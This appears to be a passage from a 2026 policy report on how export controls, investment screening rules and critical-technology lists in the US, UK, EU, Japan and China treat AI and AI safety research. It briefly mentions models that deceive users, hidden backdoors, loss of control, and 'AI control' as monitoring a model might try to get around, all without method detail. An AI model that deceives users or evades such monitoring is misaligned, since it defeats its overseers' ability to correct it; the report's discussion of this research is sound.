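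It is unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology. A user who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

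*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls distillation the government's best argument. Someone who asks a model a great many questions can use the answers to train another model that copies some of its abilities, so access might release part of the technology. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The essay concludes that the letter's legal basis is "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted most of the restrictions a week later, and the courts may never decide the question.

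Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a technical threshold for dangerous models in the holding category it used for geospatial software. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence.

### Europe, Britain, Japan and the Wassenaar deadlock

Most countries' dual-use lists, including the American one, are based on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement. This group of 42 countries, which includes Russia but not China, agrees which weapons and dual-use items to control, and each member then writes the agreed items into its own law. Every change requires consensus, and Russia has blocked most proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This undermined the plan behind section 1758, under which the United States would act first and its partners would follow within three years.

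Governments responded by coordinating informally and changing their own lists. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands followed with controls on advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Neither government named China, but Chinese chipmakers were the customers most affected. Britain added quantum computers and several semiconductor technologies to its list in April 2024. That September the United States introduced controls on similar items and exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

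The EU's list is an annex to its 2021 dual-use regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Each state issues its own licences and may control additional items to protect public security or human rights. Several had done so, leaving companies with different rules in neighbouring countries. In April 2025 the EU published a recommendation to help member states align their national lists, according to the Council of the EU. In September the European Commission added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the common list, which put into EU law many items that Russia had blocked in Wassenaar.

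None of these changes created an entry for AI models. The EU list has old Wassenaar entries for "neural computers" (devices that imitate the behaviour of neurons) and for neural network chips. They date from a time when engineers expected AI to run on hardware modelled on the brain, and exporters do not usually apply them to ordinary processors that run neural networks as software. European, British and Japanese controls therefore affect AI mainly by restricting the machines that make AI chips. Exporters could still need a licence for unlisted AI software if they knew that the buyer intended to use it for weapons of mass destruction or, in some countries, for military purposes.

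### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters argue that controls limit the number of advanced chips available to Chinese developers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. One of the main reasons is that controls on chipmaking equipment prevent Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that restrictions on chips were a bigger problem for the company than a shortage of money. Unlike Kessler, who had a policy to defend, DeepSeek had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect.

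DeepSeek's results show how much a loophole can matter. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled leading American ones. It had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Opponents of controls cited this as proof that China could succeed without the best chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had used nearly the best chips, because BIS took a year to ban the H800. The supporters' argument is stronger on hardware, but DeepSeek had also developed more efficient training methods, and the chip shortage gave it a good reason to do so.

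Smuggling and diversion have also weakened the controls. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about a million chips if all were H100s needing about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of servers and cooling, or somewhat fewer if many were newer models that use more power. This is several times Kessler's figure for Huawei's output in 2025. The two estimates cover different periods, but together they suggest that weak enforcement has done more for Chinese AI than replacing American chips with Chinese ones.

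Critics also argue that, in the longer term, controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang had an interest in selling to China, and a policy that stops a company from selling its best products will reduce its market share. But Huawei and other Chinese firms did gain customers that Nvidia would otherwise have kept, and with them money and experience they could use to improve their chips.

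The administration partly accepted this reasoning. In July 2025 Lutnick said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 is consistent with that aim. China's behaviour makes the strategy doubtful. In the summer and autumn of 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told some of them to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Beijing had also been subsidising its chip industry on a large scale since 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. The controls probably made self-sufficiency more urgent for Beijing, but it is unlikely to stop pursuing that goal if they are removed.

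Chinese companies still develop very large models, including the two with more than two trillion parameters that would fall under China's own draft export rules. It is hard to know how much better those models would be if their developers could have bought any chip. Some of the computing power came from data centres abroad, which the November rule will make harder to use. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas, which would increase their need for chips inside China.

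Congress may tighten the rules further. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed the president over chip sales during Xi Jinping's visit in September. By November, many Republicans were signalling support for a bill on stricter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). The first good evidence on the November rule should come after 17 February 2027, when data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence or end the service.

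## How investment screening defines AI

A company that buys into an AI developer has to know before the deal closes whether it must notify a government. In Britain, a notifiable deal completed without approval is void, and ministers can fine the buyer up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, CFIUS can fine parties that skip a mandatory filing $5 million or the value of the deal. Priority lists carry no such penalties, and a researcher who wrongly assumes that a project counts as "next-generation AI" loses very little, so officials can define the categories loosely.

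Vague wording in a screening law also produces unnecessary filings, because lawyers tell clients to notify when in doubt. British officials cleared 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed in 2025–26 without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). A definition that is too narrow does limited damage, since most governments can also examine deals that did not require notification. The definition mainly determines who must notify the government and wait for clearance.

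### The British schedule and its three purposes

The UK Government defines AI in a schedule to its *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations (2021), which took effect in January 2022. AI means technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data with processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of a specific objective. Cognitive abilities include reasoning, communication and planning, so the definition covers nearly all modern AI.

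The schedule is narrower than the definition because it also depends on what the AI is for. It covers a company that researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of these purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The company must do this work in the United Kingdom. The buyer must usually be acquiring more than 25% of its shares or votes, or raising an existing stake past 50% or 75%.

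Identifying "objects, people or events" is a very broad purpose. A camera system that counts shoppers identifies people, and software that flags suspicious card payments identifies events. Yet the schedule does not mention general-purpose models, which were little known outside the industry when officials wrote it. The developer of a powerful language model could argue that its work has none of the three purposes, while the schedule clearly covers a small firm selling number-plate readers. However, most large developers also do some cyber security research, which would bring them under the schedule.

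Unlike the other countries' rules, the British ones apply to domestic buyers too. Dan Spacie's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that 52% of the deals called in for detailed scrutiny in 2025–26 involved a buyer associated with Britain, and 30% involved one associated with China. Spacie's list of sectors that feature heavily in these cases every year includes defence, semiconductors and data infrastructure, but not AI.

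### The 2026 decision to narrow it

In July 2025 the government proposed a new AI schedule that would have left out companies using off-the-shelf AI only as a tool in their internal processes. It would also have added companies developing AI systems that were not available to consumers, that had new or improved capabilities, or that made computation faster.

The AI schedule drew 25 responses, more than any other. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026) records that some respondents thought the draft would still cover routine business activity that posed no threat. They suggested thresholds for computing power, an exemption for users of licensed AI, and a rule that minor technical changes to a system should not count.

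In March 2026 ministers agreed to make further changes, which they said would reduce low-risk notifications. They promised to exclude:

- the use of non-consumer AI systems for routine business
- the use of AI systems licensed from another company
- certain modifications and tests that a business carries out as part of ordinary deployment

The schedule would then mostly cover companies that create or modify AI systems. It should not cover a law firm that uses a licensed chatbot to sort documents, but it would probably still cover a company that retrains a licensed model to recognise faces, because that company has modified the system. Ministers did not commit to a compute threshold, so a buyer will still have to judge from the target company's activities whether the schedule covers it.

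The effect on the number of notifications will probably be small. The government's estimate ranged from about 35 more a year to about 10 fewer, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). That estimate covers changes to every schedule and predates ministers' decision to narrow the AI schedule further. Officials reviewed 1,220 notifications in 2025–26, so the change would be between roughly 3% more and 1% fewer. The total had grown by 141 in the previous year without any change in the rules.

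These changes were not yet law in late September 2026, when Spacie described them as still subject to secondary legislation. The existing regulations remain in force until ministers make the new ones, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK National Security and Investment Act reforms*. A buyer must therefore still apply the three purposes in the 2021 regulations.

### The EU's use of a safety category

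EU legislators drew on the AI Act instead of writing their own list of sensitive uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) requires every member state to screen foreign investments, and requires investors to obtain authorisation before buying into a company that works on certain technologies. Most of it will apply from 17 January 2028, according to MLex's *Investment screening rules published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

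Until then, the answer depends on national law. Germany, for example, already screens purchases of companies whose AI could automate cyberattacks or impersonate people to spread disinformation.

The EU's text begins with the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system and then limits it to two groups:

- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications
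- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systems based on them

The company must research or develop the technology. For semiconductors and quantum technologies production counts as well, but for AI it does not.

From 2028, the AI Act's classification of models with systemic risk will determine who needs permission to buy into their developers. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Legislators created the category in 2024 as a safety measure, and developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

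Reusing the category helps investors, because developers already have to calculate training compute and tell the European Commission when they pass the threshold. It also links two policies with different aims. The Commission can raise the threshold as technology improves. If it did so to relieve smaller developers of safety duties, investments in many of them would no longer require screening, although their models might be just as attractive to a hostile buyer. A developer can also try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If it succeeded, it would avoid both the safety duties and compulsory screening.

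The phrase "systems based on such models" could apply to many more companies than the frontier laboratories. Read literally, it covers a customer-service assistant that a start-up in Tallinn builds on an American model with systemic risk. An American company would then need authorisation to buy the start-up, even though the model itself is American. Authorities may read the text more narrowly, since it covers only technology "specifically related" to such systems. The British government has promised an explicit exclusion for the use of licensed AI, but the EU has nothing similar.

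"Suitable" is also an easy standard to meet. A general-purpose model that writes good software could help to develop a satellite, even if its developer never intended that. *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, applies the word to models as well as to the systems based on them. On that reading, many models below the compute threshold would need screening too.

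The regulation leaves out most of what the Commission put under AI in its 2023 list, including supercomputing and data analytics. Cloud providers need screening only if their government judges them critical to infrastructure. A company that makes ordinary computer-vision software falls outside the compulsory list unless it uses a general-purpose model or sells items on the EU's export control list. A separate annex keeps "AI-enabled systems" from the 2023 list, along with drones, robots and biotechnology. Officials must consider the technologies in that annex when they judge the risk of a deal, but an investor does not need authorisation just because a company works on one of them. Each member state may add to the compulsory list.

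Authorities have 45 calendar days for an initial review and can then open a deeper investigation. Other member states may comment and the Commission may issue an opinion, but the country where the target is based makes the decision. The legislators required approval before a deal closes because a completed deal could give a buyer "irreversible access" to critical technologies. Model weights are a clear example, since unwinding a purchase cannot undo the buyer's access to files it has already copied.

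### Foreign purchases of American companies

The CFIUS definition of critical technologies comes mostly from export controls and has no entry for AI. It covers companies that produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop a controlled item. If a filing is mandatory because an export authorisation would be needed, the parties must submit it at least 30 days before completion. This duty can also apply to minority stakes that come with a board seat or access to non-public technical information.

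The Commerce Department deleted its entry for model weights in November, so owning an advanced model no longer triggers this duty by itself. A developer of the largest language models could now sell a stake without a compulsory filing if it had no other controlled technology and the investor was not backed by a foreign government.

The letter that briefly restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows a weakness of borrowing definitions from export controls. Technologies controlled under section 1758 count as critical for CFIUS, and the letter relied partly on that section. For a few weeks, a foreign investor in Anthropic would therefore arguably have had to file with CFIUS because of a letter addressed to one company. Investors may not know about such a letter, whereas they can look up a published entry.

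CFIUS can still review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business, and the parties often file voluntarily to avoid trouble later. In a 2022 order, President Biden told the committee to consider a deal's effect on American leadership in fields that included AI, and told OSTP to publish a list of technology sectors important to that leadership. If a company's work is on the CET list, officials have a reason to review the deal more closely, but the listing does not oblige anyone to file.

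### American investment abroad

The US Treasury also restricts what Americans may invest in. This programme began with an executive order in August 2023, and its rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover investments in companies linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technologies or AI. The AI provisions combine uses with training compute:

| AI system that the Chinese company develops | Treatment of the American investment |
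|---|---|
| Designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but not covered above | Notify |
| Intended for cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notify |
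| Trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Notify |

The American investor has up to 30 days after completing the deal to notify the Treasury. The government uses the notifications to learn where American money is going and does not approve each investment. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received about 100 notifications in the roughly 21 months to October 2026. British officials receive that many in about a month. The low American number could mean that the rules deter investment, that few Americans were still investing in Chinese AI, or that some investors fail to notify. Treasury officials say they monitor for investments that people may have wrongly failed to report.

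A president could have ended the programme by revoking the 2023 order until Congress gave it a statutory basis in December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act lets the Treasury set technical parameters for AI and four other sectors, according to the department's announcement, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Supercomputing and hypersonic systems are new to the programme.

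In October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations under the Act that would extend the restrictions to investments connected with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also added biotechnology on its own initiative. Analysts disagree about how large the change is. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), calls the changes to the technologies and countries covered modest, although it counts the wider AI restrictions among the most significant changes. Goujon and Bouchaud, in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), call the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has been relaxed about technology controls. Wiley is judging the structure of the programme, which stays much the same, while Rhodium is judging how much investment it would forbid.

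The public can comment until 7 December, and the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The current thresholds apply in the meantime, and the new rules will not be retroactive.

### Japan's designated sectors

Japan screens foreign investment by industry under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The government designates sectors, largely using the national industrial classification. A foreign investor must notify the government before buying 1% or more of a listed company in a designated sector, or any shares in an unlisted one. The threshold for listed companies was 10% until 2020.

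Most AI developers are covered because in 2019 the government designated several kinds of software and information-processing business, although AI itself was not one of the sectors it added between 2019 and 2023. The designated businesses include accounting-software companies as well as companies training large models. This breadth is tolerable because the law exempts many investors who agree not to take a board seat, propose selling the sensitive business or seek access to its confidential technology.

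Exemptions are much harder to get in "core" sectors, which include weapons, space, nuclear power, many dual-use goods, some cyber security services, and software for several of these fields. Foreign investors cannot use the ordinary exemption to buy shares in an unlisted core company. Since 2025 the government has also tightened the rules for investors whose home country can compel them to help gather intelligence.

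The Ministry of Finance publishes a table showing whether each listed company has no designated business, some designated business or core business, so an investor can look up a company without deciding what counts as AI. Nobody publishes such a table for unlisted companies, which include most young AI developers.

### One developer under each set of rules

Suppose an unlisted developer trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells a version of it to armed forces. An Indian software group wants to buy 30% of the developer and take a board seat. In the last row, an American fund wants to make the same investment in a Chinese developer.

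| Developer's location | Who files, and with whom | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Indian group, with the Cabinet Office | Before completion | The military version's purpose, or the company's defence contracts |
| EU, from January 2028 | Normally the Indian group, with the national screening authority | Before completion | Training compute, and suitability for defence |
| United States | Both parties, with CFIUS | At least 30 days before completion | Export controls on the military version |
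| Japan | The Indian group, with the finance ministry and the ministry for the sector, through the Bank of Japan | Normally at least 30 days before completion | Software business, and probably a core sector because of the defence work |
| China | Nobody, because the American fund may not invest | – | Training compute, and military use |

The British and American entries depend on details of the military version. If it picks out vehicles in drone footage, it meets the first of Britain's three purposes. If it only drafts supply orders, it may not, but the separate schedule for defence suppliers could still apply. In the United States, software made specifically for a weapon is likely to be on the Munitions List, and the company would need authorisation to share it with an Indian investor. An ordinary chatbot installed on a military network might not be on any control list, so filing would then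 be voluntary. Some British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand investors are exempt from the compulsory American filing.

If the developer stopped selling to armed forces, the American filing would probably no longer be compulsory, and whether the British filing was compulsory would depend on whether the developer's other work served one of the three purposes. The Indian group would still have to notify in Japan, because a board seat rules out the exemption for passive investors. Nothing would change in the EU or under the Treasury rules, since 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> is three times the threshold in both.

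Suppose instead that the developer kept its military customers but had used only 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The EU would no longer presume that the model had systemic risk, but the buyer would still need authorisation because the model is suitable for defence. The American fund would still be barred if the Chinese developer intended its system for military use. If that developer had no military customers, the fund could invest and notify the Treasury afterwards.

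The Indian group could also avoid the EU's compulsory authorisation by setting up its own laboratory in Europe and hiring the developer's engineers, because the requirement does not cover new facilities, though member states may choose to screen them.

### A company that only evaluates models

The same rules apply less clearly to a company that trains no models but is paid to test other firms' systems, for example by checking whether those systems will help with a cyberattack.

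In Britain, research into whether a model can break into computer networks could count as AI research for cyber security, but checking whether a chatbot gives sound tax advice would not. The 2025 proposals had a separate condition on testing, which respondents asked the government to narrow to sensitive activities, such as the safety and security testing of frontier models. Ministers agreed to focus on testing directly relevant to national security. The schedule could therefore stop covering ordinary software testers but still cover specialist AI evaluators.

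The EU's wording is harder to apply. An evaluator studies models with systemic risk, but studying a model's behaviour may not count as research "in" the technology. Many evaluators also use a leading model to mark the answers of the model under test. Software that does this is a system based on a general-purpose model, so the evaluator would have a more obvious reason to seek authorisation for its foreign investor.

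The CFIUS definition covers companies that test controlled items, so a foreign investor in an evaluator that tests the weapons version of the model, which is controlled, may have to file. Filing is not compulsory if the evaluator tests only the public version. Under the Treasury's outbound rules, an American can generally invest in a Chinese company that only tests finished models, because the company does not develop them. This could change if the company tests prototypes for a developer, since the rules count that as development. An investment in an evaluator that builds its own AI tool for penetration testing would require a notification, regardless of how much compute was used to train the tool.

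In Japan, whether the evaluator falls in a designated sector depends on what it sells. Testing software or cybersecurity services would put it in one, but advice might not.

None of these tests covers an evaluator's early access to unreleased models and to reports of their weaknesses, which is among the more sensitive things about it. A foreign buyer could gain some of that access by acquiring an evaluator instead of a developer. In Britain, ministers could call in such a deal even if notification was not mandatory, up to five years after completion, as long as they act within six months of learning about it.

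## How the lists treat AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find and reduce their dangers. It includes evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), interpretability and robustness. The American CET list mentions some of this work, and officials have rewritten the relevant entries in each new edition since 2022. Japan's K Program mentions AI security. The European and British lists don't mention any kind of AI safety research.

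### Three American wordings

The 2022 edition had one entry on AI safety, "safe and/or secure AI". The National Science and Technology Council did not explain it, and the "and/or" meant that a project to protect a model from hackers qualified even if it did nothing to make the model behave better. The council set one limit in its introduction, which excluded "adequate test and evaluation infrastructure" as a supporting capability that every technology needs. A researcher with a new method for testing chatbots could therefore cite the AI entry, but an agency that wanted to build a shared testing facility had a weaker claim.

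In 2024 the National Science and Technology Council replaced this entry with "AI assurance and assessment techniques" and "technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use". Assurance means gathering evidence that a system meets its requirements. Almost every kind of safety work fitted one of the two new entries. For example, research on biased decisions came under trust or responsible use, and research on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, came under safety.

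The White House dropped both in 2026 and added "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". The word "safety" does not appear in the new list. The table compares how well each edition covers the main kinds of safety work.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Fits | Named, as assessment | Not named |
| Bias and unfair treatment | Arguable | Fits | No obvious place |
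| Preventing misuse, such as help with weapons | Fits | Fits | Fits if the work makes safeguards harder to bypass |
| Understanding what happens inside a model | Fits | Fits | Named |
| Loss of control | Fits | Fits | Probably fits under "control" |
| Protecting weights from theft | Fits | Fits | Fits under "AI security" |

"Control" has at least two meanings. Safety researchers use "AI control" for monitoring and restrictions that would stop a model from doing serious harm even if it tried to get around them. A military officer might take it to mean that a drone obeys orders. If officials meant the researchers' sense, the entry is a clear gain for people who study loss of control, because earlier editions covered their subject only under the general word "safety". The strategy does little to clarify which meaning officials intended. The White House wrote that artificial general intelligence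 could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", but its response was that the United States should lead in the technology, and it ruled out halting progress.

Evaluation lost the most in the 2026 list, which has a subfield for testing hypersonic missiles but none for testing AI. The word "assurance" now appears only in an entry on computing supply chains. *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, covers the greater emphasis on interpretability, control and security but not the removed entries. The subfields are only examples, and an evaluator can still argue that testing whether safeguards hold is robustness research. That argument would be much harder to make for a team that measures whether a hiring program treats women fairly.

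### The AI Action Plan's reasons

The new wording is closer to the 2025 AI Action Plan, which came out 13 months earlier, than to the 2024 list. In the plan, the White House called for breakthroughs in "interpretability, control, and robustness" because engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and so struggle to predict what it will do next. This makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence and in other work "where lives are at stake". That phrase would cover hospitals, but the passage ends with the benefits for national security. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was also to lead the proposed research programme, with help from the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre.

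Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI safeguards, welcomed this argument. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, the group called the opacity of leading models a serious national security risk and presented the research as the core of the plan.

The CET list omits AI evaluation, but the plan has a separate section on it. There, the White House asked agencies to develop the science of measuring AI, build secure places for testing systems and meet researchers at least twice a year. In another section, officials asked the testing centre to examine American models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and to check foreign models for hidden backdoors, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The omission may therefore reflect the view taken in 2022 that testing supports other technologies and is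 not one itself.

The treatment of bias changed more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the guide, though CSET pointed out that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation. The administration was still interested in political bias. It wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", and asked the testing centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Under this policy, research on a chatbot's political slant has more official support than research on racial bias in lending software.

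### Where other lists say nothing

None of the four lines in the AI entry on the EU's critical technology list mentions safety, although one of the European Commission's three criteria for choosing technologies was the risk that someone could use them to violate human rights. The EU's AI Act addresses safety by imposing duties on developers of models with systemic risk. The Act creates demand for evaluations, but European safety researchers have no line on the list to cite in grant applications.

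The undivided British entry neither includes nor excludes safety, and China's plans treat it mostly as a condition for developing AI.

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The institutes tested new models with the cooperation of the companies that made them, and both changed their names in 2025.

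In February of that year the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It also continued research on loss of control, and in July 2025 it and its partners launched a £15 million fund for work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended.

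The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He asked the centre to be industry's main contact for voluntary testing, to examine demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to assess foreign systems. That autumn, as the Action Plan had called for, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered their resistance to hijacking and how often they repeated Communist Party narratives.

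The centre changed its name again in 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The US centre's management has been less stable than the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Since then, the director of NIST has also been running the centre.

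The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Publishing a benchmark lets others run the same test, but it does not reveal what the government found when it tested a particular model.

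Control of the centre is moving towards the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move and answer to Michael Kratsios, head of OSTP, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change while the centre publishes nothing.

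On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress may not provide the money it authorises, as the history of NSF's technology directorate shows.

### How much money and research goes to safety

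ABC News reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. These budgets cover only the two testing bodies and exclude most university grants, so they understate each government's total spending on safety research.

Grants are harder to count because NSF's AI total of $965 million for fiscal year 2025 does not list safety research separately. The agency has run one programme specifically on safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which awarded $10.9 million in 2023. Part of that came from Open Philanthropy, a private foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In early 2025 the foundation offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round, four times the American centre's annual budget. Companies do a great deal of safety research but do not report their spending on it in a comparable way.

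Published papers give a rough idea of safety's share of the field. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI papers. The number roughly quadrupled over the period. About 40% had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors. The observatory used software to sort papers by subject, so the total depends on how the software distinguishes safety research from ordinary work on reliability. The count also ends in the year ChatGPT came out and excludes research that companies did not publish.

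If AI safety research's share of NSF's AI funding matched its share of papers, it would get about $19 million a year. The actual amount could be much higher or lower.

### How export rules reach safety researchers

Export rules affect researchers mainly through deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign nationals.

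The rule does not cover most academic work because of an exclusion for fundamental research. The exclusion applies to work in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, as long as they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft to make sure it does not reveal the sponsor's secrets. The rules also do not cover published information, including the weights of open-weight models.

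Safety research fits the fundamental research exclusion less well than most computer science does. The exclusion covers what a team discovers, but not controlled technology that someone gives the team for the work. Interpretability researchers may need a company's unpublished weights, and evaluators may need early access to a model. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A team that finds a reliable way to make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent may agree with the government to keep the method secret. It then loses the exclusion for that result, and the details may fall under existing controls on chemical weapons technology. Researchers who publish everything have stronger legal protection, which gives them an incentive to publish even dangerous results.

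Secrecy also limits the sharing of evaluation methods. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". The government may then ask for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Officials have not published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

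The American government has good reason to classify some of these tests, since a list of the hardest hacking tasks a model can perform would interest attackers. But a university cannot check or improve a test it has never seen, and a foreign institute can see it only if the government agrees. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. This would bring in more expertise without making the tests public, though it would add time and cost.

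### One interpretability project

Suppose a professor at an American university wins a federal grant to study what happens inside a language model when it deceives a user, and one member of the team is a doctoral student from China on a student visa.

At the grant stage, the professor must disclose any foreign jobs and funding. The student probably does not have to, because the disclosure policy is aimed at people with significant influence over the research. The university may still examine the project more closely because interpretability is now a listed subfield.

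The team begins with an open-weight model, which the student can study freely because its weights are public. The team runs its experiments on the university's Nvidia H100 chips. China cannot buy these without a licence, but using a chip does not normally reveal how to design or make one, so the student receives no controlled technology.

The team then asks an AI company for the unpublished weights of a stronger model. Giving the student access could in principle be a deemed export to China. But the Commerce Department deleted its entry for model weights in November 2026, so no entry now requires a licence for them. The company may still refuse. The department could also restrict the model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June. That letter covered foreign employees, including any who worked on safety. A similar letter to this company would force the professor to exclude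 the student or stop using the model.

The company's contract determines whether the results are free to share. The findings still count as fundamental research if the company may only remove its own secrets from the draft, but not if it can veto the paper. Losing that status would matter little today, since hardly any interpretability methods are on a control list, but it could matter later if officials added more.

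During the summer the student logs in to the university's computers from home in Beijing. The November rule on remote access to chips is aimed at data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, so the student's experiments are far below its limit. Taking the unpublished weights to Beijing on a laptop would be an ordinary export. No specific entry would require a licence for it, but the student would need one if the weights were going to a Chinese military user.

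Finally, the team wants to compare its results with an unpublished Chinese model. Here the obstacle would be China's draft catalogue, which would require a licence to send the weights of a leading model abroad.

As of December 2026, the project therefore needs no American export licence at any stage. Its main problems are the company's caution and the possibility that the rules will change by letter halfway through a four-year doctorate.

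### Does a listing help safety researchers?

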